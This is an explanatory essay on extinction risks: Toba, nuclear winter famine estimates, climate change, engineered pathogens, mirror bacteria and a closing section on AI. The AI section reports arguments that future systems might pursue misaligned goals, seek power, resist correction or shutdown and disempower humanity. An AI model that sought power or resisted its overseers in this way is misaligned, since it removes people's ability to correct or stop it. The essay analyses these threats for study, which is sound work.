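The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past two million years, suggests that people can survive very large volcanic eruptions. Communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and the genes of most great apes show no sign that their numbers crashed at the time. This evidence counts against the view, once argued by some researchers, that Toba nearly wiped out humanity. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are more dangerous and probably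 contributed to several mass extinctions, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

Modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in a single valley, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The long record does not cover such cases, but it still provides a baseline for judging claims about modern risk. For example, anyone who claims that natural disease now carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year has to explain why the risk is at least 14 times higher than in the past.

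### From burning cities to failed harvests

Human-made hazards have no comparable record, and even a small chance that they cause extinction could exceed the limits on natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their strictest limit on natural risk. They chose one in a thousand for illustration, and whether it is reasonable depends mainly on what would happen to the smoke from a nuclear war.

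A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people with blast, heat and radiation, but most of the world's population would live far from the targets. The danger to them would come from a chain of events that the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by Congress, sets out step by step:

1. The flash of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and knocking over anything alight. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and sends smoke up in a single column.
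2. Some of the smoke rises into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. It contains soot, tiny particles of black carbon.
3. Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but there is almost no rain in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. It also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and carries it higher.
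4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools and rainfall decreases.
5. Crops fail, countries stop exporting food, and people starve.

Scientists have observed some of these steps. After the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months as the sun heated it. But those fires put less than a hundredth as much soot into the stratosphere as the smallest nuclear war modelled in the best-known famine estimates would.

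Those estimates come from a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers, who in 2022 calculated how much food each country would have after six possible wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three countries in western Europe.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
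|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland would cool by up to 1.5 degrees Celsius and the main crops would provide about 7 per cent fewer calories over the next few years, the largest shortfall since global records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland would cool by almost 15 degrees, and temperatures would take more than a decade to recover. Crops would provide about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not fill the gap, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 per cent of the calories people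 eat.

The last column of the table depends heavily on how people behave. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food would stop, that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country would feed as many of its people as it could while the rest got nothing. In their model, ending trade would leave about 5 per cent of the world unfed even if harvests were normal. If countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the crops they now feed to livestock, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Governments could therefore avoid two billion deaths from starvation after a war between India and Pakistan, though they might well fail to. With 150 million tonnes, even equal sharing would not prevent mass starvation.

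The estimates leave out things that could help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little or no sunlight. They also leave out things that would worsen the famine, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage to the ozone layer and radioactive contamination. They are better read as estimates of the food shortfall than as forecasts of deaths.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

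Most researchers agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world severely, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each used fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it, so the effect on the climate was much smaller than in those studies.

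Critics objected that the simulated fires burned in a landscape like suburban Atlanta, which contains much less fuel than the centre of a crowded Asian city. They also argued that the simulation neglected moisture. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in rising smoke, which according to the National Academies can lift the smoke by several kilometres. Reisner's result therefore does not rule out nuclear winter, but it does show that the soot figures in the famine studies cannot safely be applied to every kind of fire.

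The climate effects of a nuclear war depend heavily on the fires it starts. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues found that weaker fires, with smoke rising only 2 to 4 kilometres, had a negligible effect on the climate, but that the effect grew with the fires' intensity because more smoke rose high into the atmosphere. There is little evidence from real cities. In 1943 Allied incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in Hamburg whose smoke rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. That may have been enough to reach the stratosphere over northern Germany, but the stratosphere begins considerably higher over India and Pakistan. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki burned only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

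Modern cities may burn differently again, with more concrete in some places and more plastic in others. The National Academies find the greatest uncertainty in fires, emissions and human behaviour, and do not estimate a death toll for any war. They also recommend that modellers use more realistic war scenarios. The largest of their four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the 150-million-tonne case, partly because a country would probably fire only about half its arsenal. A smaller war could still cause a terrible famine, but the lower warhead count is a reason to treat the figure of more than five billion deaths as a worst case.

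Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the disagreement partly by where scientists work. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. If burning an enemy's cities would also starve the attacker, a first strike makes much less sense, and Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in resisting that conclusion. He is probably right that they should collaborate more with outside scientists. But many critics of nuclear weapons have an interest in the opposite conclusion, and we can't work out how high smoke rises from either side's motives. Wagman's group also worked at a weapons laboratory, and its results support parts of both positions. A United Nations panel expects to publish a new assessment in 2027.

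### Why even this famine would leave survivors

In the famine model's 150-million-tonne case, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people covered still have food at the end of the second year. Some of the places that could still grow food are far from any likely target. Australia does best because it depends heavily on wheat, and cooler weather would do little harm to wheat there and might help it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably lose their imports and face large numbers of refugees.

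Researchers have begun to study what such countries could do. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter if all trade stopped, including trade with Australia. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could get a balanced diet from the foods still available after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. It also warns that nobody knows how much industry and trade would survive.

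Since stored food would last a smaller population much longer, hunger alone could cause extinction only if almost nothing grew on land or in the sea until every store ran out. This does not happen in the models, even in the worst case. Radioactive fallout would be most dangerous near the explosions and downwind, and it would lose much of its radioactivity in the first weeks.

However, survivors of a nuclear war would be poorly placed to deal with other threats. *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction by itself, but would badly damage the world's ability to respond to them. The assumption that one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause extinction is therefore hard to either justify or rule out. No step in the chain from fires to famine directly supports it, so it depends on what else might happen to a damaged world and on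 the prospects of rebuilding.

### Could heat kill everyone?

Climate change is slower than nuclear winter and lasts much longer. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming this century of about 2.8 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if governments keep all their pledges. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, in November 2025 estimated 2.6 degrees under current policies.

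These are central estimates, and the actual warming could be higher. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the evidence for governments, considers a sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 degrees likely and 2 to 5 degrees very likely, with a best estimate of 3. If the true value is near 5, emissions with a central estimate of 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 might produce about 4.

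Heat can kill people directly, because sweating stops cooling the body when the air is both hot and humid enough. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that global warming of about 7 degrees would create the first areas where even a healthy person resting in the shade could not survive the worst heat. Warming of 11 or 12 degrees would spread these conditions to most places where people now live. Later experiments found that the body reaches its limit at lower temperatures than Sherwood and Huber assumed, particularly in older people, so large numbers could die at warming well below those levels. But cooler regions would remain at high latitudes and on high ground.

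Warming would probably have to approach 20 degrees to make the planet largely uninhabitable. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made a very rough guess that there was about a 1 per cent chance of this eventually happening. His estimate now looks much too high, because scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity and renewable energy has become cheap.

A more extreme possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming adds water vapour to the air, the vapour traps more heat, and the process continues until the oceans boil away. Something like this may have happened on Venus. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, reports that the IPCC concluded in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing it. Some simple models since then suggest it cannot be ruled out, but they rely on many assumptions.

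The loss of low ocean clouds, which reflect sunlight, is a less extreme mechanism. In one model, these clouds break up suddenly when carbon dioxide reaches roughly three times today's level, adding about 8 degrees of warming. The world could approach that level by 2100 only if emissions rose very steeply, which is not where current policies lead. Reaching it is harder to rule out over a longer period, or if warming released large amounts of carbon from soils and forests.

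### How climate change could make other disasters worse

Most researchers who take climate extinction seriously do not think heat alone would cause it. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists had paid dangerously little attention to the worst outcomes. They called for research into the possibility of mass extinctions, how warming could kill very large numbers of people, and whether food shortages, conflict and political breakdown could trigger one another. They also wanted assessments that combine climate change with other threats.

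There was good evidence that higher levels of warming had been neglected. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, more than 60 per cent of the IPCC authors who answered expected at least 3 degrees of warming by 2100. Yet a separate study found that when IPCC reports mentioned a particular level of warming, it was 3 degrees or more less than 10 per cent of the time. Current projections are slightly below 3 degrees, so this neglect may now matter less for the most likely future, but it matters just as much for the worst ones.

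Historical cases suggest that similar changes in climate can have very different effects. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of trouble, but the second came when Caracol was suffering from war and inequality, and coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Modern research also links climate change to conflict mainly where governments are weak and ethnic divisions are deep. This evidence comes from much smaller temperature changes than those that worry Kemp, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold at 4 or 5 degrees.

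Aircraft could limit warming by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight, which would cost less than most alternatives. This would make moderately bad outcomes less likely, but it could create a new danger. The particles fall out within a few years, so governments would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of postponed warming could arrive within a few years, making the worst outcome more severe.

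Kemp uses this danger in an imagined route to extinction. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 degrees, and NATO begins to spray particles after a hurricane hits New York. The decision inflames tensions that disinformation has already worsened, and nuclear war follows. The resulting nuclear winter ends the spraying. A few billion people survive the cold but then face very rapid warming, new diseases from displaced animals, and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors cannot rebuild the industry needed to resume spraying, and their numbers dwindle until the last person dies in New Zealand.

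Kemp presents the story only as an illustration. It is useful for showing how disasters could reinforce one another, but it is weak evidence about probability. If each of seven steps had an even chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have a less than 1 per cent chance of happening. The total risk would be higher, because many other chains could end the same way. Climate change also plays a fairly small part in the story, since most of the early deaths come from a nuclear war, which could happen without climate change.

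### Kemp and his opponents

Ord and MacAskill both think that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, and Ord doubts that any plausible level would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Kemp objects that they have answered easier questions, such as whether some land would stay habitable or large-scale farming would remain possible, instead of whether people would survive all the consequences of warming. He is more convinced by the writer Mark Lynas, who concluded from a broad review of the science that 4 degrees of warming could threaten a global collapse and that 5 or 6 degrees might lead to human extinction.

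Kemp is right that a habitable Earth does not guarantee survival, since wars and epidemics have killed many people in places with favourable climates. But habitability matters more than he allows. As long as several regions can grow food, extinction requires a further cause that reaches all of them, and neither Kemp nor Lynas identifies one that would be likely to follow from 5 or 6 degrees of warming.

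Both rely partly on the geological record, in which large changes in climate accompanied the great mass extinctions. One recent analysis suggests that warming of about 5.2 degrees would probably cause another. The planet is also warming far faster than it did at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, when most marine species disappeared. These comparisons are alarming for coral reefs and forests, but much less informative about humans, who live on every continent, eat almost anything, and can move their crops and build shelter. A mass extinction would do people immense harm through the loss of pollinators, fisheries and fertile soil, but humanity could survive it.

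The loss of other species raises the same difficulty even without extreme warming. The conservation scientists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reviewed the evidence in 2018 and doubted that declining biodiversity alone would end civilisation, although they thought interacting environmental stresses could pose a serious threat. Kemp takes a similar view. He expects ecological collapse to be one of several causes if humanity ever dies out, and says nobody knows whether it could lead to extinction.

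The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Neither expects heat alone to kill everyone, and both accept that warming could make other dangers worse. They disagree about how large this indirect effect is and whether it can be usefully estimated. Ord thinks a rough figure is better than none, while Kemp regards precise figures as almost baseless. On present evidence, climate change looks very unlikely to cause human extinction this century, but we should be less confident of this the further warming rises above 4 degrees, because researchers have studied such warming much less.

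### From billions of deaths to the last survivor

A famine that left 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people alive would cut the population to about a fifth. To reduce today's 8.2 billion people to fewer than a thousand, a disaster would have to kill nine-tenths of the people still alive seven times in a row. Each round would be harder than the last, because the survivors would be those with the best stores of food, the mildest climate or the most remote homes, and whatever had killed the others might not kill them.

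Nuclear winter and climate change are each unlikely to kill everyone, but for different reasons. Soot from a nuclear war could ruin harvests almost everywhere within months, but most of it would be gone after about a decade, and some farmland in the Southern Hemisphere would probably keep producing food throughout. Carbon dioxide would warm the planet for many centuries, but its effects would come more slowly, which gives people time to move and change what they grow. A large enough asteroid would bring darkness, cold and fire to the whole planet, though some researchers think small groups would survive even that.

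People can also make too much of the distance between catastrophe and extinction. The survival of a few fishing villages does not make a disaster that kills five billion people and ruins civilisation much more acceptable. The arithmetic of survival also changes if a second hazard arrives while the first is still doing damage, or if the cause of death can spread between groups of survivors.

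## Could an engineered pathogen end humanity?

Unlike a famine, an infectious disease can spread with survivors from one refuge to the next. Even so, no natural disease has come close to killing all of humanity. The Black Death killed more than a quarter of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and some historians think it killed half. The influenza pandemic of 1918 reached almost every community on Earth and killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people.

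Some smaller populations have lost a larger share of their people to disease. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases at once and had no immunity to them. The Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent. If 98 per cent of the world's population died today, about 164 million people would remain.

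### What holds a natural disease back

A disease has to reach people before it can kill them, and some live on remote islands or cut themselves off once they hear of an outbreak. People also vary genetically, so a few usually resist an infection that kills most others. An epidemic runs short of new hosts as well. In the simplest mathematical model, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies:

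z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects, on average, at the start of an epidemic. If R₀ is 3 and nobody takes precautions, about 94 per cent of people catch the disease. Even if it killed all of them, about 490 million of today's 8.2 billion people would escape infection.

Evolution may also make a pathogen less deadly. A virus that quickly kills its host or confines them to bed has fewer chances to spread, so milder strains often do better. This is only a tendency, because a disease that spreads before it makes people seriously ill can kill them later and still spread almost as well.

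These limits have failed for other species. Disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. Most of the known victims were amphibians, but one was a species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island. Humans are much harder to eliminate than that rat, but a pathogen can outlast its victims if it has another place to live. A fungus that has wiped out many kinds of frog persists when they become rare because it also lives on hardier species.

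### What engineering might change

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, but a person who wanted to cause harm could aim for both spread and lethality. Each of the worst properties already exists in some natural disease. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, and chickenpox can infect more than 95 per cent of a population. No known disease has every property at its worst, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology might allow someone to create one that does. Published experiments have already made some viruses more transmissible or more lethal, and the Soviet weapons programme developed agents that were harder to diagnose and treat.

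Causing extinction is far harder than causing a pandemic, which requires only a pathogen that spreads well. To cause extinction, the pathogen would also have to kill almost everyone, including people with unusual resistance and people who had anticipated it and hidden. Its makers could not test it on a whole population beforehand, and it would begin to evolve as soon as they released it.

Extinction seems more likely to come from several causes together than from disease alone. For example, a pandemic could stop the supply of food and power, and the survivors could then fail to recover. This would be more likely if the pathogen also attacked crops, or if several pathogens spread at once.

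### Three ways to estimate the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways and stressed that the results were first guesses. The simplest used an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would.

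The second method starts from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. An earlier risk assessment estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupled the result to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

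The third method extrapolates from past violence. For each tenfold increase in the death toll, chemical and biological attacks at least that deadly are about a third as common. If this pattern continued to the largest scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack on that scale would end in extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars, assuming that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the very worst ones.

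| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Assumed chance that the disaster leads to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2% | Left to each participant |
| Pathogen research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 pandemics |
| Past terrorism | About 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 10 attacks that kill over 5 billion |
| Past wars | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 biological wars that kill over 5 billion |

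The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from the last column, where nobody has any data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100 instead, the second method would give a risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a century, and the upper end would be fairly close to the survey's 2 per cent. At the lower end, the risk would stay below 2 per cent even if every such pandemic caused extinction. The survey's participants must therefore have expected far more dangerous pandemics, or dangers other than the research this method covers.

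The third method is also weak because it extends a pattern from attacks that killed a few people, or at most thousands, to ones that would kill billions. A bomb's effects end where the blast does, but an epidemic can keep growing or die out, so there is little reason to expect one smooth pattern. The last two methods also rely on past events and don't account for biotechnology becoming cheaper and easier to use.

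Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that such uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the calculation is wrong and the risk is really 1 per cent. The overall risk is then at least 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the calculated figure. The argument is correct, but the 1 per cent figure also needs to be justified.

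The choice of method affects what governments should do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a programme that would spend $250 billion over a century on health systems, and assumed it would cut the extinction risk by a hundredth. If future lives count fully, the programme is good value by every method. With a 5 per cent yearly discount on future benefits, each year of life saved costs between $1,300 and $52,000 on the survey's figures, which is competitive with ordinary health care in rich countries. On the figures from pathogen research, it costs at least $330,000, which is too expensive to compete with that care.

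### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are a different biological danger, which came to wide attention in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned against creating them. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

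*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why immune systems might miss mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may fit as badly as a left hand in a right-handed glove. To make antibodies, the body also has to cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead.

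The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and plants. This would remove two of the protections against natural disease, because the bacteria could survive without human hosts, and isolation would help little if they were in the ground and the crops. Adamala and colleagues do not predict extinction, but they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

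Much of this is inference. The experiments used mirror molecules, and nobody knows whether a whole mirror organism would thrive outside a laboratory. It would start at a disadvantage because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. Some of the claims cannot be confirmed without making the organism, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out. But researchers can learn more from harmless tests of how mirror molecules interact with immune cells, which Adamala and colleagues recommend. The warning is more credible because some of the scientists who issued it had hoped to build mirror cells themselves.

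The decision is fairly easy because the potential benefits are small. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Drugs would offer little protection. Few existing antibiotics would work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and although companies might develop new ones for people, nobody could treat every threatened species.

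Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota who work on the underlying technology reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living components, that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell was not fully alive, and its molecules had ordinary rather than mirrored handedness. Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could make mirror life possible considerably sooner.

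So far, institutions have mostly responded with recommendations. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists in Think Global Health knew of no one still working towards it. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes a global forum to agree on red lines. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

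The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, the firmest step any country has taken. Stopping privately funded work would need further legislation, and no binding global ban exists. Scientists disagree about how early in the process to stop the research, because some preliminary steps have medical uses.

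In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention has to come first, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. A secret defensive programme could start the race it was meant to prevent. Late controls were enough for nuclear weapons but might be useless for mirror life, and developing protective technology first is not realistic if it would have to protect every ecosystem.

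### Does AI help beginners?

Making biological weapons has required skills that few people have, and AI systems might supply some of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The others could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

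Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a later analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

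The AI group did get further before failing, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, teams, or people with more time.

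AI companies set their own thresholds for this danger. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic requires its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain biological weapons. In mid-2025 both companies began to apply their stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that their strongest models had reached these levels. In February 2026 OpenAI again treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in biology, according to the system card (safety report) published with it, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3.

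These decisions are compatible with the trial. The companies acted because they couldn't rule out a substantial effect, and the trial's interval doesn't rule one out. Models have also improved since then, so the result should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. For extinction, the higher thresholds matter more. Helping novices with known pathogens would increase the number of people able to start a pandemic, but killing everyone would probably require something that even experts cannot make today.

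### Who would want to?

Most people with the means to make biological weapons have not wanted to destroy humanity. At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. But governments want weapons that spare their own people. A state might still build a far worse weapon as a deterrent, hoping never to use it, and then lose control of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed at least 66 people.

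Some groups have wanted to kill most or all of humanity but lacked the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but its attempts with anthrax failed, and it turned to nerve gas. An American group called R.I.S.E. hoped to protect nature by killing most of humanity. In one review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, killing five people.

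The letters are a reason not to rely on this separation. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American government biodefence laboratory sent them, though he died before any trial. People with both the skill and the intent may be extremely rare, but one could be enough if the technology became accessible, as with Bostrom's "easy nukes". Someone could also create mirror bacteria without wishing to cause harm. Kalra and colleagues think some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can contain the organism.

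### What defences can do

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that without any precautions each would infect five others (an R₀ of 5). If good masks prevent 60 per cent of infections, and cleaner indoor air and isolation of the sick prevent 55 per cent of the rest, the number falls to 5 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.9, and the epidemic dies out. The figures are invented, but they show how imperfect measures can combine to stop an epidemic. Protective equipment also works before anyone has identified the pathogen. Countries would need to stockpile enough for the workers who keep food, water and electricity flowing, because a pandemic could lead to collapse if they stopped working.

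Surveillance determines how early people can respond. Hospitals notice a disease when patients arrive, which is too late if the disease spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Laboratories can look for any unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour this kind of general detection, as well as vaccine designs that manufacturers can adapt quickly.

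Vaccines usually arrive later than the other defences. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast but still too slow to prevent millions of deaths. Someone who designed a pathogen might also try to defeat vaccines and drugs. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore assumed that stronger health systems would prevent 20 per cent of deaths in ordinary biological attacks but only 1 per cent of the extinction risk. The 1 per cent figure, like their other inputs, is a guess, and it may be too low for masks and clean air, which are harder for a pathogen's designer to overcome.

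Other measures aim to prevent an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request and who they are. This could stop an amateur, but it does little against a government with its own equipment, and it works poorly if some companies don't check.

Governments can also restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for such work, allows borderline projects after independent review, and does not prohibit developing vaccines and treatments. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for natural outbreaks. This objection is strongest for pathogens that might arise naturally, and does not apply to mirror bacteria, which cannot arise naturally.

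The main safeguard against state bioweapons programmes is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans them but has no inspectors. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

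## How could artificial intelligence end humanity or take its future out of human hands?

Unlike a pathogen, a sufficiently capable AI system might anticipate the defences people build against it. In 2023 hundreds of scientists, AI developers and public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers describe two main ways AI could take the future out of human hands. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work on which economies and states depend, even if each system does roughly what its users ask. Neither would necessarily kill everyone, so the claim that AI could cause extinction needs further argument.

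### The argument for loss of control

The argument has five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue long-term goals.
2. The goals of some of these systems will differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so these systems will try to gain them and to stop people from changing them or switching them off.
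4. People will fail to correct or stop them in time.
5. The result will be permanent, because humanity will die out or never regain control.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an early, careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided it into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Estimate |
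|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower almost all of humanity permanently | 40% |
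| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied the problem for two decades, is far more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for the same conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every capacity, would defeat humanity. But they argue that the outcome is still predictable, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can predict who will win without being able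 to predict the champion's moves.

A figure above 90 per cent requires great confidence in all five premises. If each were 98 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 90 per cent likely. At 80 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent likely, and at 50 per cent each, only about 3 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different conclusions.

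### Why MIRI expects the premises to hold

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes make a system more powerful by connecting more chips. An AI that was good at AI research could help build a better version of itself, which could do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

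MIRI describes an AI as having a goal when it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its plan. This definition doesn't require desires or feelings. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, which requires persisting when something goes wrong. MIRI thinks this persistence is almost the same thing as pursuing a goal.

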